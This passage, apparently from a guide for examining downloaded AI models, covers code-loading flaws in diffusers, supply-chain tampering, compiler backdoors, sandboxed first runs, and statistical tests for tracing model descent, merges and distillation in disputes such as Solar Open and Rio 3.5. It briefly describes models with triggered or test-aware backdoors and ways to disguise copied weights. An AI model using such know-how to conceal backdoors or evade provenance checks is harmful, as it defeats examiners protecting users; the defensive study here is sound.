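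Many users skip this step and rely on the trust_remote_code setting, which is supposed to stop a model's own code from running without permission. In 2026 researchers found that the setting didn't always work in diffusers, Hugging Face's library for models that generate images, video and audio. *FaceHugger* (Zaban and Shani, 2026) traces the problem to a check in the wrong place. The library checked for custom code while downloading a model and stopped if it found any, unless the user had given permission. A later step worked out again which code to load and then ran it, so code that the check had missed could run without permission.

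This could happen in several ways:

- The two steps used different rules for recognizing custom code, so a repository could include a file that the check overlooked and the loader ran (CVE-2026-44827).
- The library fetched the configuration first and the other files in a separate request. An attacker could change the repository between the two (CVE-2026-45804).
- The check examined one repository while the code came from another, or the library skipped the check because the model was already on the user's disk (CVE-2026-44513).

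In Zaban and Shani's tests, the gap between the two requests was about 0.3 seconds. An attacker could hardly time a file swap to fall within that gap for a chosen victim, but someone who controlled a popular repository could switch the files back and forth and catch a few of its many downloaders. Specifying an exact commit prevents this, because both requests then fetch the same version. It doesn't protect against the first flaw, because the malicious file can be part of the specified version from the start, though an examiner could still notice an unexplained Python file in the folder.

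Hugging Face fixed all of these flaws in diffusers 0.38.0, released at the end of April 2026. The check now happens where the library loads the code. Zaban and Shani also reported a related flaw in Transformers that affects users who have already given permission. In some cases the library fetches a newer version of the code than the one the user reviewed, prints a warning, and runs the code anyway. An examiner should therefore record which version of each library they used, since the same folder can be safe with one version and dangerous with another.

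### Libraries, compilers and reproducible builds

Reading a safetensors file depends on the safetensors library, which depends on Python, which someone compiled from source code into machine code. The examiner is trusting all of this software without having read it. Even a GGUF file with no code in it can be dangerous if the program that opens it has a bug. *Bleeding Llama* describes such a bug in Ollama, fixed in version 0.17.1, where a crafted model file could expose the contents of memory.

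Reading a library's public source code isn't enough, because the installed package may contain other code. In December 2024, attackers tampered with the automated build process of Ultralytics, a popular Python library for image recognition. Versions 8.3.41 and 8.3.42 included a cryptocurrency miner that was not in the public source code. The project's own publishing system uploaded both versions, so checking where they came from would not have revealed the miner.

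A reproducible build would have exposed the difference. A build is reproducible if anyone with the same source code, tools and instructions gets a bit-for-bit identical file. Several people can then build the library independently and compare their hashes with the published version's. Liu and Tsai did much the same when they repeated the quantization of GGUF models. To make a build reproducible, developers have to remove sources of variation such as timestamps and file order. Comparing builds won't reveal malicious code in the source, because it will appear in every copy. Independent builders also need the source, which NVIDIA does not publish for much of CUDA, the software that most large models use to run on its chips.

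In his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, described how a program built from clean source code can still contain a backdoor. A compiler is the program that turns source code into machine code, and developers usually compile a new version of a compiler with the old one. Thompson imagined a compiler altered to recognize the Unix login program and insert a secret password into it. Anyone who read the compiler's source would see this alteration, so he added a second one, which recognizes the source of the compiler itself and inserts both alterations. After compiling this version once, the attacker can delete both alterations from the source, and the compiler will still put them back when someone uses it to rebuild the compiler from the clean code.

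Ordinary reproducible builds don't catch this, because everyone who uses the same bad compiler gets the same bad result. David A. Wheeler developed a test called diverse double-compiling, which uses a second, unrelated compiler:

1. Compile the suspect compiler's source with the second compiler. The resulting program has different bytes from the suspect, but it should behave as the source specifies.
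2. Use that program to compile the same source again.
3. Compare the result with the suspect compiler, byte for byte.

If the suspect follows its source, it should produce the same output as the program from step 1, which follows the same source. If the suspect contains Thompson's trick, the output of step 2 will lack it and the files will differ. The second compiler doesn't have to be perfect, as long as it doesn't contain the same trick. The test requires compilers that always give the same output for the same input, and a mismatch may only mean that some detail of the build differed. In his 2009 dissertation, Wheeler proved that the method works under stated assumptions and applied it to four compilers, including the widely used GCC.

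Hardly anyone checking a model will rebuild the libraries from source. For most purposes it is enough to install pinned versions, compare their hashes with the published ones and look for known vulnerabilities. A laboratory that examines models for a court or a government would have more reason to rebuild them.

### The first run

The examiner should do the first run on a temporary machine with no network connection, passwords or access keys. The examiner downloads everything beforehand, including any configuration that the release takes from its base model, and then records which programs start, which files they open and whether anything tries to connect to the internet. The examiner should be able to explain each attempted connection, though an attempt is not proof of an attack, since ordinary libraries also check for updates.

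Keeping access keys off the machine limits the damage if every earlier check misses something. In July 2026, intruders broke into Hugging Face using a malicious dataset that ran code on one of the company's data-processing machines. According to Zaban and Shani, the intruders then collected credentials there and used them to reach several internal clusters.

If a model does nothing suspicious on its first run, that is only weak evidence that it is safe. The Mir2k trojan checked whether it was running in a test environment, according to ThreatRoundup, and it would not have started unless someone ran the displayed command. The timdedid template did nothing until specific words appeared. The examiner should test the model with and without tools, using any phrases the template checks for, and keep the restrictions on network access and commands when the model goes into regular use.

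## Testing descent by comparing weights

Two developers can train the same network design on the same data and still end up with very different weights, because each starts from different random numbers. Someone who fine-tunes an existing model leaves most of its weights close to where they were. An examiner who has the files of two models can use this difference to test whether they are related:

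1. Match the tensors. Pair each array in one model with the array that does the same job in the other, and convert both to the same number format.
2. Choose a statistic that measures how alike two arrays are.
3. Calculate it for control pairs with the same architecture, some of them related and some not.
4. Calculate it for the suspect pair and see which group of controls the result resembles.

Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, followed these steps for Llama 2 7B, an open-weight model from Meta. Their related controls were three models with a documented descent from it. Their unrelated controls were seven models that other developers had trained from scratch with the same architecture. On a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated, two chat models made from Llama 2 scored 0.995 and 0.996. Code Llama, which Meta trained much further, scored only 0.336. An examiner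 who had used only the chat models as related controls might have set the threshold at 0.9 and missed it. The highest score for an unrelated model was 0.0004. (The paper's text says that all seven were below 0.00005, but its own list of scores has one exception.)

Thakur and Khoury call a suspect related if it scores higher than every unrelated control. With only seven controls, an unrelated suspect has a one-in-eight chance of scoring highest by luck. Seven controls can't support a stronger formal claim, although the gap between 0.0004 and 0.336 is reassuring. To reduce the chance of a false match to one in a hundred, an examiner would need 99 independently trained models of the same architecture. Fine-tuned versions of the same control don't count separately, because they share most of their weights.

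### Solar Open 100B

On 1 January 2026, Ko Suk-hyun, head of the Korean company Sionic AI, claimed that a new Korean model, Solar Open 100B, was derived from GLM-4.5-Air, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Solar's developer, Upstage, was one of five teams in a government project to build Korean foundation models. According to KoreaTechDesk, the ministry in charge does not count a model as trained from scratch if it reuses any pre-trained weights, so Upstage could have lost its place over the accusation.

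Ko had compared the two models' normalization weights, which are scale factors that keep the signals inside a network within a workable range. He used cosine similarity, which treats each array as an arrow and measures how closely the two arrows align, with 1 for the same direction and 0 for a right angle. Sionic AI's *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited* reports his result as 0.99, while KoreaTechDesk reports it as 96.8%.

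Either number sounds damning, but normalization weights are nearly all positive and close to a common value, so any two sets of them point in roughly the same direction. Take the arrays (0.9, 1.0, 1.1) and (1.1, 1.0, 0.9). One rises where the other falls, yet their cosine similarity is

(0.9 × 1.1 + 1.0 × 1.0 + 1.1 × 0.9) ÷ (0.9² + 1.0² + 1.1²) = 2.98 ÷ 3.02 = 0.987

Subtracting each array's mean first solves this. It leaves (−0.1, 0, 0.1) and (0.1, 0, −0.1), which point in opposite directions. The cosine is then the ordinary correlation coefficient, which here is −1.

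The same thing happens with long arrays. If two arrays have the same mean *m* and spread *s*, but their variations around the mean are unrelated, their cosine similarity is about *m*² ÷ (*m*² + *s*²). With a spread of one tenth of the mean, that is 1 ÷ 1.01, or about 0.99. Ko's figure is therefore about what we would expect from two unrelated models whose normalization weights vary by around 10% of their mean.

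Ko's own company, Sionic AI, published the correction. When it subtracted the means, the correlation between Solar and GLM fell to about 0.01. The company also ran the controls missing from the original analysis. INTELLECT, a true descendant of GLM, had a correlation of about 1.0 with it, while an unrelated model from Microsoft's Phi family scored about 0.02, close to Solar's result.

Upstage had already defended itself in public on 2 January, when its chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, presented training logs and checkpoints to about 70 people from industry and government and some 2,000 online viewers, according to Digital Today. Digital Today and The Asia Business Daily's *Upstage Firmly Denies Chinese Model Plagiarism Allegations* both report that he called the LayerNorm similarity a statistical illusion, and he was right about that.

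Some of Upstage's other arguments were weaker. Kim said that the normalization weights make up only about 0.0004% of the model, and that the other 99.9996% is completely different from other models. The first number is plausible, since 0.0004% of 100 billion is about 400,000 weights. But the small size of one part doesn't show that the rest is original. Showing that requires comparing the rest with other models. KoreaTechDesk reports 0.0004% as the share of parameters that matched GLM's, which seems to be a misunderstanding.

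Kim also said that Solar's tokenizer shares only about 80,000 of its 196,000 entries (41%) with GLM's, whereas tokenizers from the same family generally overlap by more than 70%. This is decent evidence that Upstage built its own tokenizer, but weaker evidence about where the weights came from, because a developer can replace a model's tokenizer and keep most of the network.

Sionic AI's correction covers only the normalization weights, so it isn't a full test of descent either. But it makes it very unlikely that Solar is an ordinary fine-tune of GLM, since INTELLECT kept GLM's pattern almost perfectly and Solar has no trace of it. Anyone who still has doubts could next compare the large matrices, which hold nearly all of a model's parameters.

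### Pangu and Qwen

A similar dispute in 2025 was harder to settle because the two models had different architectures. Yoon and colleagues claimed that Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE descended from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Pangu is a mixture-of-experts model, which contains many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. Qwen2.5-14B has no experts. The accusers theorized that Huawei had "upcycled" Qwen by copying its layers to make the experts and then training further.

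An examiner can't line up all the tensors of two such models, so the accusers used a much coarser statistic. They measured the spread of the attention weights in each layer and compared how it changes from the first layer to the last in each model. They found a very close match and argued that further training would not have erased the pattern. They also pointed to similarities in other parts of the attention layers.

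Huawei's research lab denied that it had built Pangu by further training another company's model. It said that the architecture contained important innovations of its own and that the lab had followed the license terms of the open-source code it used. Defenders of the model also objected that the method gave high scores to pairs of models that nobody suspected of being related.

The criticism of the method is serious because the statistic reduces billions of weights to a few dozen numbers, which may follow a similar trend in any deep network. Suppose the spread in four successive layers is 1, 2, 3 and 4 in one model and 1.1, 1.9, 3.2 and 3.8 in another. The correlation is 0.99, but the models may have nothing in common except that the spread grows with depth. Subtracting the mean, which exposed the mistake in the Solar case, doesn't help here because the shared trend remains.

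That doesn't clear Huawei, since a true descendant would also produce a close match. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to apply the statistic to many unrelated models of similar depth and to models known to be upcycled, then check whether Pangu scores like the upcycled ones. In *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) cite the accusation as one of the cases that show the need for methods with known error rates, but they do not treat it as proven.

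### Rio 3.5

A comparison of weights in June 2026 held up much better. Rio de Janeiro's municipal IT company, IplanRio, had published Rio 3.5 Open 397B and described it as a further-trained version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B. On 14 June the developer Nex-AGI claimed that the release was a merge of Qwen with its own model, Nex-N2-Pro. AkitaOnRails' *The Rio 3.5 LLM Controversy. Plagiarism?* (2026) summarizes the evidence.

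Nex-N2-Pro is itself a further-trained version of Qwen. Rio and Nex would therefore resemble each other even if IplanRio had never touched Nex's weights, and a high similarity between them would prove little. Nex-AGI needed a test that removed what both models had inherited from Qwen. It started from the formula for a merge with a share α of Nex:

Rio = α·Nex + (1 − α)·Qwen

Subtracting Qwen from both sides gives

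Rio − Qwen = α·(Nex − Qwen)

In words, if Rio is a merge, its changes from Qwen are a scaled-down copy of Nex's changes from Qwen. Real files won't satisfy the equation exactly, because saving the merged weights rounds them. The examiner therefore looks for the α that makes the sum of the squared errors as small as possible. If r is the list of Rio's changes and n the list of Nex's, this is

α = (r · n) ÷ (n · n)

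where the dot means multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up the results.

Suppose three weights are (1, 2, 3) in Qwen, (2, 0, 4) in Nex and (1.6, 0.8, 3.6) in Rio. Nex's changes are (1, −2, 1) and Rio's are (0.6, −1.2, 0.6). Then r · n is 0.6 + 2.4 + 0.6 = 3.6, n · n is 1 + 4 + 1 = 6, and α is 0.6. The fit is perfect, since 0.6 times each of Nex's changes gives exactly Rio's change. In the real models, Nex-AGI reported these results:

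| Part of the network | Estimated α | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Routed experts | 0.571 | 0.993 |
| Output layer | 0.574 | 0.991 |
| Attention | about 0.585 | 0.986 |
| Linear attention | about 0.586 | 0.984 |

The fit appears to be the cosine between the two lists of changes. If so, a value of 0.993 means the merge formula accounts for about 98.6% of the squared difference between Rio and Qwen in the experts. Among the routed experts, α varied by only about 0.0016. Nex-AGI rounded the recipe to 0.6 Nex and 0.4 Qwen.

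These numbers are hard to explain otherwise. If IplanRio had fine-tuned Qwen independently, its changes should have pointed in a different direction from Nex's. *Witness Overlap* (Li, Zeng et al., 2026) compared models fine-tuned from the same parent in 16 families and found an average cosine of only 0.023 between their changes. If IplanRio had instead fine-tuned Nex, the fit could have been high, but α should have been close to 1. The small differences in α between parts of the network are unexplained, but they could come from a merge that used slightly different proportions for different parts.

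Nex-AGI also removed the built-in instruction telling the model that it was Rio, and asked it 120 questions about its identity. The model answered "Nex" 95 times and never answered "Rio". Models can pick up a wrong name from training text, so this is much weaker evidence than the weight comparison.

On the model page for *Rio-3.5-Open-397B*, prefeitura-rio now confirms the merge. The developer says it merged Nex-N2-Pro with Qwen and then distilled a stronger model into the result, but uploaded the merged version by mistake. It apologizes and promises to upload the correct model. This explanation is consistent with the weights, which look like a plain merge, but no one can tell from the published files whether a distilled version existed at the time. An upload error also doesn't explain why the original page credited Qwen but not Nex.

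AkitaOnRails did not repeat the calculation. On 15 June he still described it as the work of an interested party that no one independent had yet reproduced. This matters less because the developer admitted the merge and named both parents, though without giving the proportions. Anyone checking the proportions will need the original upload, since IplanRio has removed many of the weight files from the current version.

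### When someone has reordered the neurons

All the comparisons so far assume that neuron number 500 in one model corresponds to neuron number 500 in the other. It doesn't have to. Consider a tiny network with two hidden neurons that computes

3·f(2x) + 7·f(5x)

A network with two hidden neurons computes 3·f(2x) + 7·f(5x), so its incoming weights are (2, 5) and its outgoing weights are (3, 7). Listing the second neuron first gives 7·f(5x) + 3·f(2x), which is the same function, but the file now stores the incoming weights as (5, 2) and the outgoing weights as (7, 3). The correlation between the old and new incoming weights is −1. Someone who wanted to hide a copied model could reorder its neurons throughout without changing any of its answers.

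Thakur and Khoury tried this on fine-tuned versions of Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2.5. The cosine similarity between each model and its parent fell by more than 93%. Researchers have found several ways around the problem.

Zeng and colleagues observed that the overall direction of a model's parameters settles during pre-training and hardly moves during fine-tuning, so it can serve as a fingerprint of the base model. Their 2024 method, **HuRef**, builds on this observation. Reordering the parameters would change their direction, so HuRef compares certain products of weight matrices in which the order cancels out. It then turns the result into a picture so that people can quickly see whether two fingerprints are alike. Thakur and Khoury point out that an early pre-training checkpoint would be a poor reference because its parameters haven't yet settled.

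**REEF** (2025) compares two models' activations, which are the numbers passing through a chosen layer when a model runs. The examiner gives both models the same prompts, works out which prompts produce similar activations in each model, and compares the two patterns. The similarity between two prompts is a sum over all the neurons, so the neurons' order doesn't matter and the two models can have different numbers of them. However, the examiner has to be able to run both models, and unrelated models may organize the same prompts in similar ways.

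The evidence on REEF is mixed. Its underlying measure, centered kernel alignment (CKA), did only moderately well in Thakur and Khoury's tests. Among their small GPT-2 models, CKA scored a randomly chosen related pair above a randomly chosen unrelated pair 86% of the time. Qiu and colleagues report that REEF's recall (the share of derived models it detects) fell to about 0.1 when they tested each model against 50 candidates. They attribute the drop to accumulated false alarms, but those would lower precision, not recall, so something in their account is wrong and the figure needs checking before anyone relies on it.

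**Independence tests.** Unrelated models to use as controls are scarce, so Zhu and colleagues (2025) use shuffled copies of one of the two models instead. If the two models started from separate random numbers, the order of the neurons in one is unrelated to the order in the other, so shuffling one model's neurons should make no systematic difference to the similarity. The examiner makes, say, 99 shuffled copies of one model and compares each with the other model. If the original order gives a higher similarity than all 99 copies, the chance of that happening with independent models is 1 in 100.

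This version fails if someone has reordered the suspect model's neurons, because their order is then random too. A second test handles such cases for networks, like Llama's, where each neuron has two separate sets of incoming weights. It matches the two models' neurons using one set, matches them again using the other, and checks whether the two matchings agree. In related models they should agree even after reordering, while in independent models they should agree only by chance. This test no longer gives exact probabilities, but it reliably separated related from independent models in experiments.

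**Centered residual signatures** are the method Thakur and Khoury used to compare Llama 2 with its relatives. In most modern networks, each block adds a correction to the signal passing through it. The method multiplies the block's outgoing weight matrix by its incoming one. In the tiny network above, the product is 3 × 2 + 7 × 5 = 41 before the swap and 7 × 5 + 3 × 2 = 41 after it, so the order of the neurons doesn't affect the result. In a real model, the product is a large square matrix.

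These matrices have the same weakness as normalization weights. Training gives them all a strong common component along the diagonal, whatever the model's ancestry. The method therefore subtracts the average of the diagonal from each diagonal entry before taking the cosine. The subtraction reduced the spurious similarity between independent GPT-2 models from 0.027 to 0.0015.

The main controlled test used small GPT-2 models of about 30 million parameters. Descendants made by fine-tuning, quantizing or pruning (setting some weights to zero) scored at least 0.855, and no other model scored above 0.004. Students distilled from the original model scored about 0.002, the same as unrelated models, which is the correct result for distillation. Reordering the neurons of the larger public models changed their scores by less than one part in ten million.

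Plain cosine similarity was just as accurate on models that nobody had disguised, so the more complex method is useful mainly when an examiner suspects concealment. Even then, it can still be defeated. In one experiment on a very small network, deliberate training lowered a descendant's score to the threshold for unrelated models and reduced its performance by only 1.5%. Getting the score reliably below the threshold reduced performance by 12%. The method also can't compare models with different numbers of layers or different widths, so it could not have settled the Pangu dispute.

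### Which model came first

A similarity score between two models is the same in either order, so it can't show which descends from the other. Even at a score of 0.99, either model could descend from the other, or both could descend from a third. Release dates can help establish the order, but a developer can publish an old model late.

Li and colleagues infer which of two models is the parent by using a third model from the same family, which they call a witness. In a two-dimensional example, the parent's weights are at (0, 0). Two developers fine-tune it in unrelated directions, which puts one child at (1, 0) and the other, the witness, at (0, 1). From the parent, the directions to the two children are at a right angle, so their cosine is 0. From the first child, the directions to the parent and the witness are 45 degrees apart, so their cosine is 0.71. The examiner calculates this cosine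 from each of the two models being compared and picks the one with the lower value as the parent.

Real models behave much like this. Li and colleagues tested 176 checkpoints from 16 families and found an average cosine of 0.023 from the parent's position and 0.553 from the child's. The rule identified the parent correctly 95.3% of the time with a single witness and 99.4% of the time when they averaged over all available witnesses. A variant that compares only the main directions of change was correct in every case with all witnesses, and found the original base model in all 16 families. Two older rules were much less accurate. Choosing the model with the smaller overall weights was right 76.9% of the time, and a rule based on how extreme the largest weights are was right 74.4% of the time.

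The rule can fail when the child has changed very little compared with the witness, or when the two have changed in similar directions. It gives the right answer only if the cosine between their changes is less than half the ratio of the size of the child's change to the size of the witness's. If the child has changed a tenth as much as the witness, a cosine of 0.05 is enough to produce a wrong answer.

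A merge can badly violate this condition. In the Rio case, suppose an examiner used Nex as the witness to test whether Qwen or Rio came first. From Qwen's position, Rio and Nex lie in almost the same direction, so the cosine is about 0.99. Rio lies between the other two, so from its position Qwen and Nex are in nearly opposite directions and the cosine is close to −1. Under the rule, the examiner would wrongly conclude that Qwen descends from Rio. Other Qwen descendants would make better witnesses. In Li and colleagues' tests on merges within a family, a single witness gave the right direction of descent about 96% to 97% of the time, and using all the witnesses raised this to between 97.5% and 100%.

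Telling a parent and child from two siblings is harder. Li and colleagues were right in about 82% of such cases, after balancing for the different numbers of each. They checked their answers against what developers declare on Hugging Face, which may be wrong in places. The method subtracts weights position by position, so it needs models whose neurons are in the same order. They did not test it on models that someone had tampered with.

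### Several parents

When the possible parents are known, the examiner can extend the Rio equation by adding a term for each candidate and solving for all the shares at once. A share near zero suggests that the candidate contributed nothing. This works only if the merge was a simple weighted sum and the candidates include the actual parents.

Qiu and colleagues start from a longer list and try to find every ancestor on it. Their method, called Model Provenance Set, compares the models' outputs, so it doesn't need weights at all:

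1. Give the suspect model and all the candidates the same prompts (the researchers used 100,000 unfinished sentences) and measure how much each candidate's answers differ from the suspect's.
2. Find the closest candidate and test whether it is closer than chance would explain. To do this, shuffle the differences among the candidates many times and see how often a shuffled list produces such a close match.
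3. If chance is an unlikely explanation, put the candidate in the set of likely ancestors and remove it from the list.
4. Repeat until no remaining candidate stands out.

The researchers collected 455 models with up to 3 billion parameters. When 50 candidates included two true ancestors, the method found both 96% of the time, and the sets it returned averaged 2.1 models. The two ancestors in these tests were successive steps in a chain, such as a model's parent and grandparent, so the experiments don't show how well the method would find both parents of a merged model.

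The statistical guarantee is also narrower than a court might assume. The test checks whether all the candidates are equally close to the suspect. Unrelated models can also differ in how close they are to it, for example because one of them learned from similar data, and the researchers acknowledge that models from the same family can cause false matches. They suggest using the result as a "Non-Infringement Score" to support developers accused of copying. The score averaged above 0.85 for models with no ancestor among the candidates and close to zero for the others. A high score would only have helped a company in Upstage's position if the candidates included the model it had supposedly copied. Even then, it would mean that the test had found no sign of descent, which is weaker than showing independence.

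### Family trees

With enough members of a family, an examiner can try to reconstruct the whole tree from their weights. Horwitz and colleagues' MoTHer, published in 2025, first assumes that models a short distance apart are probably parent and child, so it connects all the models using the shortest total length of links. If each fine-tuning moves a model one unit in an unrelated direction, a grandchild is one unit from its parent but about 1.4 units from its grandparent, so this method tends to recover the true links. MoTHer then infers which model in each linked pair is the parent using kurtosis, a measure of how extreme the outlying weights are, which tends to change steadily in one direction during training.

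Finding which models are linked seems easier than finding which one descends from the other. Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, built 25 trees of seven or nine models and report that reconstructions based only on the distance between weights contained every true link in all 25. The distances don't show which of two linked models is the parent. In Li and colleagues' tests, MoTHer picked the correct base model in only 18.8% of the language model families.

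Once the base model is known, though, every link in a tree has to point away from it. An examiner could therefore use a witness test to find the base model and weight distances to find the links. The two sets of results make this combination look promising, but they come from different collections of models. Ogawa and colleagues also fine-tuned all their models with the same settings, while public model families are less uniform.

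Ogawa and colleagues designed their own methods for people who can't get the weights but can see the probabilities a model assigns to text. Fine-tuning makes the training examples more probable, and later descendants usually keep some of that increase. A child should therefore fit everything its parent learned, plus one new task. Their main method calculates this difference for every ordered pair of models and chooses the tree that fits best overall. It identified the correct parent 74% of the time using the actual training examples, and 56% of the time using similar examples the models had not seen. For a tree of seven models, random guessing would be right about one time in six.

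The method assumes that the examiner knows all the tasks used for fine-tuning and has every model in the tree. Public collections are rarely that complete, because developers often don't release their intermediate checkpoints. If a model's parent is missing, a method that has to give every model a parent will choose the wrong one. Merged models cause a more basic problem, because they have more than one parent and a tree allows only one. Rio 3.5 has two parents, and one of them, Nex, descends from the other.

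## Testing origin from outputs alone

When a model is available only through an API, its answers can still help with three questions:

- Does the suspect model descend from a known model?
- Did its developer train it on a known model's outputs?
- Is a remote service running the model it advertises?

Similar answers don't settle any of these by themselves, because two unrelated models trained on the same public text also resemble each other.

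### Agreement on the next token

A fine-tuned model often still predicts the same next token as its parent. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, use this to test for descent:

1. Choose short random prompts with no obvious continuation. ("To be or not to" is useless, because nearly every model continues it with "be".)
2. Record the most likely next token from the suspect, from the possible parent and from a set of control models that are clearly not the suspect's ancestors.
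3. Calculate how often the suspect agrees with each of the others.
4. Test whether it agrees with the possible parent more often than with every control, by more than luck would explain.

Suppose the suspect agrees with the possible parent on 620 of 1,000 prompts and with the closest control on 540. With randomly drawn prompts, the difference between the two rates would typically vary by about 2.2 percentage points. The 8-point difference is about 3.6 times that. If the suspect were no closer to the possible parent than to the control, the chance of a difference this large would be about 1 in 7,000.

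The researchers tried the test on more than 600 models from Hugging Face, with up to 4 billion parameters. With 3,000 prompts per model, 90% to 95% of the cases of descent it reported were real (its precision), and it found 80% to 90% of the real cases (its recall). Precision was close to 100% when the examiner already suspected a particular parent. When the researchers chose the most informative prompts, 500 prompts gave similar accuracy.

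Going from 500 to 2,000 prompts on the smaller models raised recall from 56% to 77% but lowered precision from 95% to 92%, because the test began to pick up slight similarities unrelated to descent. The choice of controls matters more. Precision fell below 10% with four controls picked at random from the same varied collection. Two coding models may agree more with each other than either does with a general chatbot, so an examiner who suspects a coding model needs other coding models as controls.

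Even good controls can't fully solve the problem of shared training data. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) shows this with Pythia, a family of research models from the non-profit EleutherAI. Two of its 1.4-billion-parameter models came from separate training runs on nearly the same text, one with duplicates removed. Their outputs matched on 79.8% of prompts, while one of them matched its own fine-tune on only 77.1%. The ten controls scored between 49% and 65%, so anyone using the test would have wrongly concluded that the two independent models were related, with the odds of a coincidence put at about 1 in 100,000. The prompts came from text that all these models had probably trained on, which may have exaggerated the agreement. The mistake is still serious because a company accused of copying may well have used the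 same public data as its accuser.

### The order of the training data

Kuditipudi and colleagues avoid this problem by testing for something that two developers would not share even if they used identical data. Developers normally shuffle their training text into a random order, and a model remembers the text it saw late in training slightly better than the text it saw early. The researchers call this palimpsestic memory, after parchments on which traces of older writing remain under the new. The test looks for the original developer's order in the suspect model:

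1. Take a random sample of passages from the original model's training data and note when the model saw each one.
2. Measure how probable the suspect finds each passage.
3. Subtract the same measurement from an independent reference model, since some passages are easier to predict for any model.
4. Check whether passages from later in training tend to score higher.

If the suspect is independent of the original training run, its scores can't depend on that run's shuffle order. The calculation therefore gives an exact p-value, which is the chance of seeing a correlation at least this strong if the two are independent. The correlation is usually between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs many passages. A correlation of 0.02 could easily arise by chance across 100 passages, but the probability of that falls below one in a billion across 100,000.

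The researchers tested 41 derivatives of Pythia and of Ai2's OLMo models, with 1 to 12 billion parameters. They report p-values of at most one in 100 million in all but six cases, though their tables appear to show seven exceptions. The three clearest failures were small Pythia derivatives that had become much worse than their parent at predicting ordinary text, so their developers had lost the trace of the parent only by damaging the model. None of the unrelated models they checked, including Llama 3, gave a p-value below 0.1. The test also showed that a widely used Pythia model is probably mislabeled. It was supposedly trained on the data without duplicates, but it matched the order of the data with duplicates, with a p-value of about 10^-60.

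The test needs many more queries than next-token agreement does. The researchers used 100,000 passages of 64 tokens for the Pythia derivatives and a million or more for the OLMo ones. They estimate that a test with 64 million tokens of training text would cost about $180 at May 2025 prices for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini. The test works best when the service returns token probabilities, but the examiner can also estimate them from repeated answers to the same prompt. With a single answer for each of 3 million prompts, the p-value for one OLMo model was still 0.00016.

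The bigger obstacle is that the examiner must know the order of the original model's training data. Ai2 and EleutherAI publish enough to reconstruct it. Moonshot doesn't publish enough to do this for Kimi K2.7 Code, so an outsider could not use this test to find models derived from it. Moonshot could run the test itself. The researchers suggest that a developer could let others check the result by disclosing the order of a harmless part of the data, such as the Wikipedia articles.

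A low p-value rules out independence but doesn't prove descent, because a model distilled from the original also depends on the original's training run, through the outputs it learned from. Distillation would probably leave a much fainter trace than fine-tuning, but the experiments concentrated on fine-tuned and averaged models and don't show how much fainter.

Sometimes the examiner can't question the model and has only text it may have written, such as a social media account's posts. The researchers retrained copies of the original model on the last part of its training data in a different order, then checked whether the text was more probable under the original than under the copies. In small experiments, a few hundred tokens were often enough. The method became unreliable after fine-tuning on as few as 1% of the number of documents used in the original training. Another method, which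 counts phrases shared with the training data, needs less computation but required several hundred thousand tokens.

### What distillation leaves behind

A student model distilled from a teacher model's outputs reproduces some of the teacher's patterns. *Who Taught You That?* (2025) reports that measuring how similar the two models' answers are, or how probable the teacher's text is under the student model, doesn't reliably identify the teacher. Grammatical patterns worked better. Replacing each word with its part of speech turns both "The cat sleeps" and "A dog barks" into article, noun, verb. Teacher models differ in which of these sequences they use most, and their students reproduce those differences. Accuracy was well above the 20% expected from guessing, but the paper acknowledges considerable room for improvement.

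Another approach compares the student with an earlier checkpoint of itself. Suppose the checkpoint has an average prediction error of 1.20 on teacher A's answers and 0.80 on teacher B's, and the finished student has errors of 0.90 and 0.70. The error fell by 0.30 for A and 0.10 for B, which suggests that the student was trained on A's answers. The student still predicts B's answers better, but perhaps only because B writes predictable text.

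Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* on 19 small students they had trained themselves, and picked the right teacher from four candidates every time. They also correctly picked DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, from ten candidates as the teacher of seven public models. In one experiment, they could identify the teacher after the student had trained on only 32 of the teacher's answers.

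These tests assumed that the real teacher was among the candidates. When the examiner also had to decide whether any of them was the teacher, the method detected only 13 of the 19 students. After the researchers removed the real teacher, the method never named another model as the teacher if they had set the threshold using that teacher's other students. Without such students, it wrongly named another model in 5 of 19 cases. The method also depends on access to the teacher's reasoning. When the researchers used only R1's final answers, they identified none of the public students correctly.

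An outside examiner may not have a suitable earlier checkpoint, and someone may have trained the student further since distillation. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*, therefore use only the models' current answers. They build a grammatical profile of each candidate teacher and discard the patterns that all candidates share. They then test whether the student is unusually close to one candidate's profile, relative to how close the other candidates are to that profile. This comparison prevents a candidate with an average style from appearing to be every student's teacher.

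The test covered 12 public models that various groups had made by further training two models distilled from R1. The table shows how many of the 12 each method correctly traced to R1.

| Test prompts | Jang and colleagues, answers only | Rawat and colleagues' method, checkpoint from before distillation | The same method, checkpoint from after distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math, set 1 | 12 | 12 | 3 |
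| Math, set 2 | 12 | 12 | 3 |
| Conversation, set 1 | 12 | 0 | 2 |
| Conversation, set 2 | 12 | 4 | 2 |

The last column shows that an apparently reasonable choice of checkpoint can hide the evidence. If the earlier version had already learned from R1, comparing it with the later one removes most of that evidence. The perfect scores in the first results column call for some caution because Jang and colleagues designed the winning method and ran the comparison themselves, and all 12 models come from two parents with the same teacher. In a separate test on 19 students with three different teachers, their method detected 18 when the subject was math and 15 when it was conversation, and it made no false accusations when they removed the real teacher. Accuracy fell sharply when the candidates included close relatives of the teacher. Some kinds of further training also made an earlier teacher impossible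 to identify, so failing to find a teacher doesn't show that there wasn't one.

Even a correct match may not support an accusation against the developer. People publish large collections of chatbot conversations, and a model trained on one can pick up the chatbot's grammatical habits even if its developer never queried the chatbot. The open web also contains a growing amount of AI-written text. To check for this, an examiner could test other models trained on the same public collections but otherwise unconnected with the supposed teacher. If these controls show the same habits, the match is weak evidence that the developer secretly collected outputs.

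### Accusations against named developers

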